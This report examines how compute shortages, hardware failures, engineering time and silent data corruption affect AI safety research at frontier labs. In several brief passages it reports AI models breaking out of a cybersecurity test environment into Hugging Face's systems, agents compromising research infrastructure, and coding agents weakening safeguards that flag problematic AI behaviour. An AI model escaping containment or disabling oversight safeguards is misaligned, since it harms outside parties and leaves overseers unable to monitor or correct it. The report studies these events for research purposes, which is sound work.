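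Evictions also matter only where large and small jobs share machines. Meta designed these two clusters for a wide variety of research, and jobs on about 4,000 GPUs used only 12% of the clusters' computing time. A lab that gives a whole cluster to one training run has no small jobs there to evict.

### The Superalignment dispute

The best-documented case of a safety team running short of computing power is at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, both leaders left and the company dissolved the team, which by then had about 25 members.

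Six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. They said it had a much smaller amount from the regular quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for flex compute. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's requests for comment. Leike had already complained publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

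The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five of them said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever stopped working at the company after that, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had struggled from the start.

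In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published more details in the New Yorker, which thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

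If the 1–2% is a share of the number of chips, and the team's chips were slower than average, then the team had less than 1–2% of the company's computing power. Old clusters might also fail more often, although the quoted account doesn't suggest that this one did. A team's losses depend partly on which cluster it gets, and even clusters built to the same design can fail at different rates. Two such clusters at Meta had 6.5 and 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that the difference may come from heavier workloads on the first.

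In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that the 20% was always meant for safety efforts across the whole company and not for one team, that the commitment ran over several years, and that it was still upholding it. This is consistent with the journalists' figures, since OpenAI could have given one team 1–2% and devoted far more to safety elsewhere.

OpenAI's announcement supports both readings. It introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, so many people took the computing power to be for the team. But it also said the 20% was for the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said that other teams would contribute.

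The amount was unclear too. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The promise also covered only compute "secured to date", which makes it much smaller than it sounds. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year. If its stock of chips has grown at the same rate, the chips it had in July 2023 would be 1/27 of its total three years later, and it could have kept its promise with 20% of those, or about 0.7% of the total. The figure would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

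The dispute shows very little about unreliability. Neither Kahn's article nor the quoted parts of the New Yorker's mention failed hardware as a reason for the refusals. Failures also couldn't explain such a large gap. If OpenAI had given the team 20% of its compute and failures had then destroyed a tenth of it, the team would still have had 18%. The accounts describe executives who turned down requests, so the shortage came from the company's priorities. The case does support the premise that safety research can have low priority for a lab's computing, at least at one company between 2023 and 2024. If a large run had needed extra GPUs at that time, the team would have struggled to keep its own.

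### When safety work comes first

In a more recent episode, however, the same company gave safety work priority. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused much of its research until it could move the work to more secure environments, which caused long delays. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. While many jobs were still waiting to move, OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment work first.

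For a while, then, OpenAI had less usable infrastructure than it needed, much as it would after a wave of hardware failures, and safety researchers were first in line for it. This is only weak evidence about what would happen after ordinary failures, because the company had just had a serious safety incident and was under pressure to show that it was responding. Moving first also doesn't mean getting more GPUs. Still, it shows that safety work's weak claim on computing time in 2023 was not permanent.

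Some safety work has a strong claim on computing time because the job it supports can't go ahead without it. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers (inference is the computing a model uses to generate answers). The 20% applies only to monitored inference, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't reveal how much of its total compute this involves. If monitored inference made up a quarter of the total, for example, monitoring would add about 5%.

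Hardware failures are unlikely to displace monitoring that a lab's own rules require for a training run. The lab couldn't free up computing for the run by turning off the monitors, because its rules would then forbid the run. Failures might even increase monitoring, since the system would have to check any answers the model had to regenerate. Work that no rule requires is much easier to cut, including most interpretability research, many ablation runs and evaluations that explore a new question.

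### Whether more computing would mean more safety research

Losing GPUs does little harm to a team that is short of something else, such as good ideas or people to carry them out. The Superalignment team was apparently short of GPUs. It published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

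When OpenAI announced a grant for independent researchers, it wrote that companies like itself are in a unique position to pursue alignment research that depends on frontier models and "significant compute". In September 2026, OpenAI also said that compute limits research progress in general, and may become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks. For example, if AI agents write the code for an experiment in minutes, researchers will spend more of their time waiting for GPUs to run it.

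A formula gives some idea of how much a cut would matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. The formula implies that labour and computing each make the other more useful. Researchers need GPUs to test their ideas, but have little use for GPUs if they have no ideas to test.

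If safety research follows the same formula and a safety team's labour stays constant, a 10% cut in the team's compute would slow its progress by about 5%, since 0.9^0.45 is about 0.95. In the imaginary lab with six units of safety compute, safety research slows by about 0.5% if all work loses the same proportion of its compute, and by about 8% if the whole loss comes out of safety compute. If the lab had only two units of safety compute, taking the whole loss from them would slow safety research by 27%.

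Greenblatt's formula describes progress in AI software, and nobody has fitted it to safety research. Some safety work, such as reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, needs much less computing than the formula implies. In other cases a smooth formula understates the problem, because a team without enough GPUs to hold a large model in memory can't study that model at all, however long it waits.

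### Growth and recovered computing time

A lab's computing grows so quickly that failures may seem unimportant. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly, at about threefold a year.

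If computing grows fourfold a year, the time it takes to make up for a 10% loss is ln(1/0.9)/ln 4, or 0.076 years, which is about four weeks. At threefold growth it is about five weeks. A lab that loses a tenth of its computing to failures therefore has as much left as a perfectly reliable lab would have had a month earlier. (This treats spending as a measure of computing, although prices change and newer chips do more work for the same money.)

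If failures keep destroying 10% of the lab's computing time as the total grows, the lab stays four weeks behind where it could have been. For most purposes that is a modest delay, but it could matter more if safety researchers have to finish their work on a model before the lab releases it.

Growth in a lab's compute also helps safety research only if the lab increases the safety team's compute budget. If a lab quadruples its research compute within a year and keeps safety's share at 6%, safety researchers get four times as much as before. If it leaves their budget unchanged, their share falls to 1.5%. This choice affects safety researchers far more than a 10% loss from failures would.

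The same is true of computing time that engineers recover by making a cluster more reliable. In the example of the 50-day run, raising ETTR from 90% to 97% frees about 1.6 million GPU-hours. If a lab gave 6% of that to safety, in line with Anthropic's estimate, safety researchers would get about 95,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 560 GPUs for a week. That would help a small team. But the lab could instead start its next training run four days early and give safety researchers nothing.

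A fixed minimum share would reduce this uncertainty. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. Gan tested several rules that keep safety's share constant and found that a lab lost little by committing to one before it knew how productive safety research would be, unless that research also made its models more capable.

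How well a guaranteed share of computing would protect safety work from failures depends on whether the lab measures it in chips or productive hours. Safety researchers with a right to 6% of the lab's chips lose time only when their own machines fail. If they instead have a right to 6% of all productive hours, every failure in a large training run slightly reduces what they get. Neither guarantee would protect them if the lab could suspend it whenever an important run fell behind schedule.

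### How to test for displacement

Anthropic's 6% figure can't show whether failures reduce safety work, because it covers only eight days. A test would need the same figure over many weeks and a record of failures. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data to check such measurements. It expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow AI development.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a form of disclosure that would come closer to showing whether lost computing time is taken from safety work. It is meant for verifying an agreement to slow down AI development, but the same records could serve both purposes. Each company would log all its computing and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Idle compute would be a separate category that includes downtime, spare machines and new racks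 not yet in use. In an invented example, 7% of a company's compute is idle and 4% goes to research that doesn't make its models more capable.

Suppose a company published such figures for a year. If computing time for safety research regularly fell in the weeks when downtime rose, while time for capability research stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the lost time was being taken from safety work. If both fell by the same proportion, safety work would be bearing only its share of the loss.

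Using the proposal this way has three difficulties. First, chips are busy when they repeat steps after a crash, so that work would probably count as capability research rather than idle time, which would hide part of the loss. Second, Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer, so a company's safety share could be smaller under their definition than under its own. Third, they estimate that even with stronger auditing, a company determined to mislead could introduce an error of about 6%. If that means 6% of all its compute, the error could be larger than the whole safety budget.

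A lab could run a more sensitive test on its own records. Meta's scheduler already logged which jobs failed, which other jobs those failures evicted, and how many GPUs each job was using. If a lab kept similar logs and also required users to label each job with its purpose, it could count the hours that safety work lost to failures in other teams' jobs.

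## Engineers' time, research tools and ablation runs

Scheduler logs of that kind would record GPU-hours but not the time of the engineers who keep experiments running. An engineer who spends a week finding out why a training job has slowed down can't spend that week building tools for interpretability researchers, and a lab can't make up for the lost time by renting more chips. Hugging Face reckons that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 today if they had enough computing power, so a team that small would lose a third or more of its output for the week if one person was diverted.

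### The odds that a small job finishes

If failures arrive at random, on average once every F GPU-hours, a job that uses G GPUs for T hours has a probability of e^(−GT/F) of finishing without a failure. Epoch AI derives F = 50,000 from Meta's Llama 3 run. The table applies that rate to four jobs.

| Job | GPU-hours | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs for 36 hours | 288 | 99.4% |
| 64 GPUs for 48 hours | 3,072 | 94% |
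| 16,384 GPUs for 3 hours | 49,152 | 37% |
| 384 GPUs for 30 days | 276,480 | 0.4% |

The first row is Hugging Face's standard ablation run, a model with 1 billion weights trained on 45 billion tokens. A researcher could run a hundred of these and expect fewer than one hardware failure in total.

The rate understates failures on some clusters. Epoch AI points out that new hardware fails more often during its break-in period, and that Meta's data came from GPUs in their stable phase. Eight-GPU jobs on Meta's older research clusters failed about once per 9,200 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 64-GPU job would finish without a failure about 72% of the time. But when a small job fails, it loses only the work since its last checkpoint and the time spent waiting for a new machine.

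A researcher running a small experiment is more likely to lose time to a bug, a queue or a missing tool than to a hardware failure. On the larger of those Meta clusters, program errors ended far more jobs than hardware failures did.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that disruptions affect compute and engineers' time differently. On 20 July, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran its training environments and then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, describes a sharp fall in the compute used for reinforcement learning while teams reconfigured their workflows, though some of the fall came from the company's deliberate two-week pause. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra models further, and within a week the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement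 learning on them fell by 59%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed GPUs almost at once, but nobody could recover the hours that engineers had spent rebuilding their workflows.

### What went wrong with SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* gives an unusually frank account of where engineers' time goes. It describes how the company trained SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 H100s for nearly a month. At Epoch AI's failure rate, a run of that size should have five or six hardware failures. Hugging Face mentions occasional restarts after machines failed, but its expensive problems came from software.

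Within hours of the launch, the number of tokens processed per second dropped sharply and kept dropping. The ablation runs had shown nothing like it. Since then, the team had started using its full 24-terabyte dataset and set a much larger number of training steps, and some hardware might have deteriorated. The engineers suspected the hardware first. Their monitoring showed that the sharp drop coincided with slow disk reads, which led them to the storage system. Several teams shared this system, which was nearly full and had started moving parts of the training data to a slower remote store in the middle of the run.

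The engineers copied the whole dataset to each machine's own disks instead. Machine failures then caused longer delays, because a replacement machine arrived empty and took three hours to download the data, or an hour and a half to copy it from a neighbouring machine. So they kept one spare machine with the data already loaded. While it waited, the spare ran evaluations and development jobs, so in this case the precaution gave evaluators some extra computing time.

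The drops in speed continued, and the team reproduced them on a single machine. It got the same result on every machine it tried, which ruled out a hardware fault. The size of the drops depended on how many steps a run was set up for. A run set up for 32,000 steps had small drops, and one set up for 3.2 million had severe ones. The cause was the data loader, the program that feeds text to the GPUs, which was building an enormous index that took up more and more memory. The team replaced it with the loader from its previous model, SmolLM2.

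The replacement loader read each document's sequences in order, so one long, low-quality code file could fill an entire batch and make the loss jump. Because its cluster reservation was already running, Hugging Face shuffled the data on every machine in advance instead of rewriting the loader. The shuffle took about an hour.

Training then ran for two days with no sign of a problem in the logs. At around 1 trillion tokens, however, the team compared SmolLM3's test scores with those of SmolLM2 at the same stage and found that the new model was doing worse, even though it had 3 billion weights and SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion.

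The earlier ablations, which the team had run to choose a design, now also helped narrow down the cause. They had already tested each change to the architecture and the data, so few possible causes remained. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM3 needed because it didn't fit on one GPU. To check, the engineers trained a model of SmolLM2's size on the SmolLM3 recipe, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with it had consistently higher loss and lower scores.

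The team found the bug when it compared the weights. Training starts from random weights, which a program generates from a number called a seed. Each layer was split across two GPUs that used the same seed, so the two halves of the layer started out correlated. The fix was to add each GPU's position in its group to the seed. The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores, but had to restart the run from the beginning. Otherwise, it expected to end up with a model about as good as SmolLM2 that had cost almost twice as much to train.

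The ablations had also helped to hide this bug. Hugging Face's ablations with 3 billion weights had used tensor parallelism too, and their results "made sense". If the changed model and the baseline contain the same bug, the difference between them can look reasonable. A comparison with SmolLM2, a model from outside the experiment, exposed the problem, and it was possible only because the team had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints. A bug that weakens both models in a safety ablation could similarly mislead a researcher into concluding that removing some dataset makes little difference, when in fact the model trained on that dataset hadn't learned much from it.

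Hugging Face's own accounts give the cost of each part of the project:

| Phase | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 | 63.2% |
| Ablations for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 | 15.8% |
| Ablations for later stages | 192 | 10 | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Restart and debugging | 384 and 192 | 3 and 4 | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Total | | | 437,760 | 100% |

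(The playbook's text gives 20 days for the first set of ablations, which would add about 23,000 GPU-hours.)

The restart and debugging used 40% as much computing time as the more than one hundred ablations combined. Hardware failures probably used far less. Even if each of the five or six expected failures had stopped all 384 GPUs for an hour and a half, the time it took to copy the dataset, they would have used about 3,200 GPU-hours, a fourteenth of what the restart and debugging used. Finding the bug took only a day. Engineers can lose weeks to the opposite mistake, taking faulty hardware for a software bug.

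Later in the project, a tight deadline led Hugging Face to start post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, before it had set up many of its evaluations. RULER, which measures how well a model handles long documents, wasn't ready until a few days before the release. The company calls this a mistake. Staff also discovered, only by chatting with the model, that the company's software had deleted all system messages, which tell an assistant how to behave, from the training data. These were ordinary tests of quality, but safety evaluations need the same kind of preparation, and a deadline could leave too little time for them too.

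### Getting activations out of a large model

Interpretability researchers depend even more on engineers, because they need software that training and serving a model don't require. A training program computes activations, uses them and discards them, so a researcher who wants to train a sparse autoencoder needs software to collect them.

In a model that spans several machines, the first task is to find the activations. With pipeline parallelism, the layer being studied is only on certain machines. With tensor parallelism, each GPU may hold only a slice of an activation, so the program has to collect the slices, join them in the right order, and copy the result out of the GPU's memory without holding up the next batch. A mistake here may not cause a crash, because slices joined in the wrong order still form a list of numbers of the right length, and the autoencoder will train on it.

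Storage is the next difficulty. An activation from a layer of width 8,192 consists of 8,192 numbers. At 2 bytes each, that makes about 16 kilobytes per token, and a sample of 1 billion tokens takes up

8,192 × 2 bytes × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 16 terabytes

At 4 bytes per token, the text would take about 4 gigabytes, so the activations from a single layer are about 4,000 times as large. Llama 3's 70-billion-weight version has 80 layers, and saving the activations from all of them would take about 1.3 petabytes.

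Each machine in Hugging Face's cluster, for example, has 28 terabytes of fast local disk, enough for one such layer but not two. At the speed the team downloaded its training data, copying one layer to a machine would take about two hours, and copying all 80 would take nearly a week.

The activations also need shuffling. Neighbouring tokens in a document have related activations, so a batch drawn from one document shows the autoencoder only a narrow part of what the model does. Hugging Face had much the same problem with its long code files. Shuffling is awkward when the data doesn't fit in memory, and one standard solution takes two passes. In the first, many machines read the data and send each activation to one of, say, 1,000 files at random. In the second, a machine loads each 16-gigabyte file into memory, shuffles it and writes it back. Every activation is read twice and written twice,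 for a total of about 66 terabytes of traffic for a single layer.

*The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how Anthropic's datasets became too large to shuffle on one machine, so it had to spread the work over many. Datasets have grown since then, up to the 110 petabytes of Gemma Scope 2. Replaying stored activations, as Koriagin and colleagues did, would make them much smaller. At a width of 8,192, the 20 million activations that were nearly enough for their small autoencoder would take about 0.3 terabytes, which fits on a laptop, and the 160 million for their larger one would take 2.6 terabytes.

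Computing the activations takes relatively little GPU time. Running text through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 1 billion tokens through a model with 70 billion weights takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would need about 130 hours for that. This is less than half the GPU time of one of Hugging Face's small ablations, and hardware would almost never fail during a job of that size. Some teams may do better to recompute activations as needed than to store them. How much interpretability research a lab can do on a large model may then depend less on GPU-hours than on whether someone has written software that works at that scale.

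### Ablations that repeat pretraining

Some safety questions need a lot of computing time because researchers can only answer them by training the model again. One example is whether removing the relevant documents from a model's training data keeps it from learning how to make biological weapons. To find out, researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and compare them.

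O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, using different degrees of filtering. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Filtering did no visible harm to their unrelated abilities, but they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

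SmolLM3's costs allow a rough estimate of what such experiments take. The computing a training run needs is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so all but the first of these figures scale the cost of SmolLM3's main run by that product.

| Experiment | Tokens | Estimated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, from scratch | 45 billion | 290 |
| 3 billion weights, continued from a checkpoint | 50 billion | 1,300 |
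| 3 billion weights, from scratch | 100 billion | 2,500 |
| 6.9 billion weights, from scratch | 550 billion | 32,000 |

Training one filtered and one unfiltered model of the largest size would take about 64,000 GPU-hours, more than half of what Hugging Face used for all its SmolLM3 ablations. Each additional filter would add another 32,000, not counting repeat runs to separate a real effect from chance. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the first two models would cost roughly $100,000 to $190,000. That is a serious expense for a university group but a very small one for a company that spends billions on research compute.

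Capability researchers can save compute by branching from an existing checkpoint, but that often doesn't work for this kind of safety research. To choose the data for the later stages of training SmolLM3, Hugging Face took a checkpoint at about 7 trillion tokens and trained it on different mixtures for 50 billion tokens. This works well for testing whether new data helps, but it can't show what would have happened if the model had never seen certain documents, because by 7 trillion tokens it may already have learned from them. A researcher could branch from an earlier checkpoint, but only if the developer had kept one from before the model saw those documents.

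Using a smaller model also saves money. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI was developing Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion weights, it ran some of its ablations on a model with 3 billion. Hugging Face has found that a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, but that a change that helps needs a longer test before anyone can rely on it. Safety researchers have the added problem that a small model may fail a test of dangerous knowledge simply because it is small. If the unfiltered model fails too, researchers can't tell from the comparison whether the filter worked. For a similar reason, Hugging Face avoids tests with free-form answers in its small pretraining ablations, since models at that stage rarely know enough to get them right. The most informative ablations for dangerous abilities therefore tend to be expensive.

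### Whether AI agents relieve the shortage

Staff time would be a weaker constraint if AI agents could do the engineering, and at the leading labs they already do some of it. In September, OpenAI wrote that agents excel at troubleshooting its research infrastructure, though it based this on accounts from its staff. Several of its teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the company's main technical support channels.

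In November, OpenAI gave figures for particular kinds of work in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that between 1 August and 18 October agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% of tasks that involved writing code for model inference and serving.

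Monitoring suits an agent because much of the work is reading logs at all hours. An agent might have noticed the hung job at Argonne sooner than the launcher did. It could also have connected SmolLM3's falling speed with its slow disk reads. The seed bug would have been harder to find because the loss and the logs both looked normal. An agent would have had to compare the test scores with an older model's and judge that the gap was too large.

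The 79% is the share of tasks that succeeded, not the share of faults that agents detected. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November figure comes from a similar method, an unnoticed fault might not lower it.

The 25% may matter more for interpretability. Software that extracts activations resembles software that serves a model to users, because both must run a model across many GPUs and move large amounts of data without slowing the model down. If agents find the two equally hard, they are least helpful with the tools that interpretability researchers most need from engineers.

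Agents are improving quickly at longer tasks. In March, agents working without help succeeded at an estimated 13% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In October, they succeeded at an estimated 35%. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise could come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Over the six months to September, more than half of the successful tasks of that length needed at least one human intervention.

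Agents also need accelerators. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices the company charges customers. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the same money would rent 800 to 1,600 GPU-hours, enough for three to five of Hugging Face's small ablations every day. The agents presumably use fewer GPU-hours than that, since customer prices include a margin. Still, an agent that saves an engineer's time uses up some of the compute budget. Agents can also increase demand for experiments. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number per person in August, although the company also had more compute by then.

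For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers how much they would sacrifice to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute or, alternatively, 40% of its staff. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that 101 people answered and that the question was about three months of access. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research progress, losing 40% of labour slows progress by about 24% and losing 30% of compute slows it by about 15%. People who would accept either loss for the same benefit must therefore value compute more, relative to colleagues, than the formula implies. That makes sense if agents are already doing part of the colleagues' work. The choice was hypothetical, though.

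OpenAI counts the workweeks' worth of contributions that its researchers make to each area. Contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any area. The company attributes the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the July incident at Hugging Face. The count is only a proxy for time worked, but it suggests that infrastructure trouble doesn't always take people away from safety, since the July incident, a serious failure of containment, helped increase the work done on it.

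Agents that repair infrastructure also create work for people, who have to check the repairs. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Anthropic has described a more cautious procedure, in which its model Claude diagnoses a broken pipeline, repairs it and tests the repair, then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer saves the time needed to find the fault but still has to understand the fix well enough to approve it.

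Outsiders can't easily measure how much all this speeds up a lab. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, the assessment's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR could publish less than half of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted the rest.

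The estimate concerns how fast models become more capable, and a lab's safety researchers won't necessarily speed up by as much. If new models arrive 1.9 times as often, interpretability researchers have about half as long to adapt their tools to each model, collect its activations and train new autoencoders before the next model replaces it. Agents would have to nearly double the speed of that work for researchers to cover each model as thoroughly as before.

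## Silent data corruption and what it does to a model

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when a faulty chip produces a wrong number without triggering an alarm. Hung jobs and slow disks delay a lab's work, but they don't usually put wrong numbers into a model. With SDC, the job keeps running, the wrong number goes into the next calculation, and the optimizer adjusts the weights using the result. Safety researchers may then study a model that differs from the one the training program should have produced, without anyone at the lab knowing.

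### Telling corruption apart from other trouble

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective GPUs at ByteDance, distinguishes silent data corruption from two kinds of failure that engineers notice at once. In a crash, the program ends abnormally. In a detected unrecoverable error, the hardware or software catches a fault it can't repair and stops the program before the damage spreads.

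Error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits stored alongside the data, catch many memory faults. The common kind corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but can miss three or more (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*). ECC also can't help when the stored numbers are right but the processor does the arithmetic wrong.

Software bugs and unstable training are harder to rule out because they can look exactly like silent data corruption. Rerunning the same steps often helps tell them apart.

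| Trouble | What engineers see | What tends to happen on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware crash | The job stops with an error | It runs normally on a replacement machine |
| Detected memory error | The chip reports a fault | It runs normally on a replacement machine |
| Software bug | Anything from a crash to poor test scores | The problem recurs at the same point on any machine |
| Training instability | The loss jumps or keeps rising | The problem recurs if the data and arithmetic are the same |
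| SDC | Often nothing, sometimes a jump in the loss, a NaN or a misleading crash | The problem vanishes, or recurs at another step on the same faulty chip |

The rerun is only a clean test if a healthy cluster gives the same numbers every time, and many don't.

An error that is silent when it happens can still cause a crash later. In one ByteDance case, a GPU miscalculated a remainder that should have kept each token's number within the size of the vocabulary. The program then looked up a vocabulary entry that didn't exist, and crashed. The error message pointed to the lookup, so the engineers suspected a bug, though the code there was correct.

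### How one wrong number reaches every copy of the model

Large models usually train with a 16-bit number format called bfloat16. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and seven hold the fraction. The damage from a flipped bit depends mainly on which bit it is. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, a study of injected faults, give the rule for exponent bits, which they number from 0 to 7. If bit j flips from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of

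2^(2^j)

Suppose the correct gradient for some weight is 0.001. A flip in the last fraction bit changes it by less than 1%. A flip in exponent bit 3 multiplies it by 256 and gives 0.256. A flip in exponent bit 7 gives about 3 × 10³⁵. (Flips from 1 to 0 shrink the number instead, which usually does less harm.)

Suppose the job trains 1,000 copies of the model, and one computes 0.256 where every other copy computes about 0.001. The average is about 0.00126, or 26% too high. All 1,000 copies receive this average and apply the same wrong update.

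If an error enters before the gradients are averaged, it spreads through the average to every copy of the model. The copies still match, so comparing them won't reveal the error. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regular checks that the weights of all copies are identical to the last bit. These checks catch a chip that makes a mistake after the averaging, when each copy updates its own weights, but Altenbernd and colleagues point out that checksums of the weights don't deal with earlier errors. The Laguna team did find one machine whose arithmetic was silently wrong, which showed up as overall gradient sizes of around a million.

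Averaging helps most when the error is confined to one weight's gradient, because 999 correct values dilute it. An error in an activation is worse because it passes through all the later layers on that GPU and can distort the gradients of many weights before any averaging takes place. When Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated faulty GPUs in *LLM-PRISM*, errors in weight gradients did little damage, while errors in activations and in the gradients passed between layers did much more.

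A very large error can wipe out the gradient for a whole training step. Training programs usually limit the overall size of the gradient, ‖G‖, to some maximum τ by multiplying the entire gradient by τ/‖G‖ whenever ‖G‖ exceeds τ, a procedure called clipping. The program calculates ‖G‖ from the sum of the squares of the individual gradients. The square of 3 × 10³⁵ is too large for the computer's number format, so ‖G‖ becomes infinite and the multiplier becomes zero. Every gradient in the model is then zero, including the correct ones. The optimizer still moves the weights, but only in the direction of its running average from earlier steps.

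Altenbernd and colleagues saw this happen on a single GPU. They argue that one bad chip in a large cluster could waste the work of thousands of others for that step, though they didn't test this. When they turned clipping off, one corrupted gradient made the optimizer's running average of squared gradients infinite. The affected weights stopped changing, and training stalled permanently.

### How often it happens

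ByteDance has the most direct measurement of how often silent data corruption occurs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks calculations while a model trains. During 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents, or about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs.

Meta's failure figures for Llama 3 cover 54 days of training, or about 21 million GPU-hours. Meta attributed six interruptions in that time to SDC, while at ByteDance's rate there would have been about 11 incidents. The difference could be due to chance, since a process that averages 11 events will produce six or fewer about 8% of the time.

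The two companies also counted different things. All six of Meta's cases interrupted the job, whereas only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN. At that rate, ByteDance would expect about two visible failures in 21 million GPU-hours, compared with Meta's six. By this comparison, Meta had visible failures more often than ByteDance, and it may have had many more incidents that it never noticed.

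| Training | What the company counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Interruptions attributed to SDC | One per 3.5 million GPU-hours |
| ByteDance, with AEGIS | Confirmed incidents, mostly without visible failure | One per 1.9 million GPU-hours |
| Job on about 32,000 GPUs (Meta) | Interruptions from SDC or other numerical trouble | About one per 1.5 million GPU-hours |
| First Gemini models (Google) | Estimated SDC events | One every week or two |
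| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Replayed steps with confirmed corruption | About one in 6,700 steps |

The figure for Meta's larger job is an estimate, with GPU-hours calculated from the job's overall failure rate. Salpekar and colleagues put 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, in this category. Some of the corruption was discovered only because evaluations of the model gave bad results, and these cases often needed manual investigation.

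For Gemini 2.5, Google automatically repeated any training step whose metrics looked suspicious. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays involved real corruption, or about 0.015% of all steps. At that rate, a run of 154,391 steps, like the one at Argonne, would have about 23 corrupted steps. The other 94% of replays were false alarms, which is acceptable when replays take up only a quarter of a percent of the run.

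These rates depend on the detector as much as on the hardware. Google's method can't find corruption that leaves the metrics looking normal, because only abnormal metrics prompt a replay. AEGIS can, but it checks only a sample of the large matrix multiplications and ignores some parts of the model. Other tests at ByteDance found one more faulty GPU during the same period, and its error was in a part that AEGIS didn't cover.

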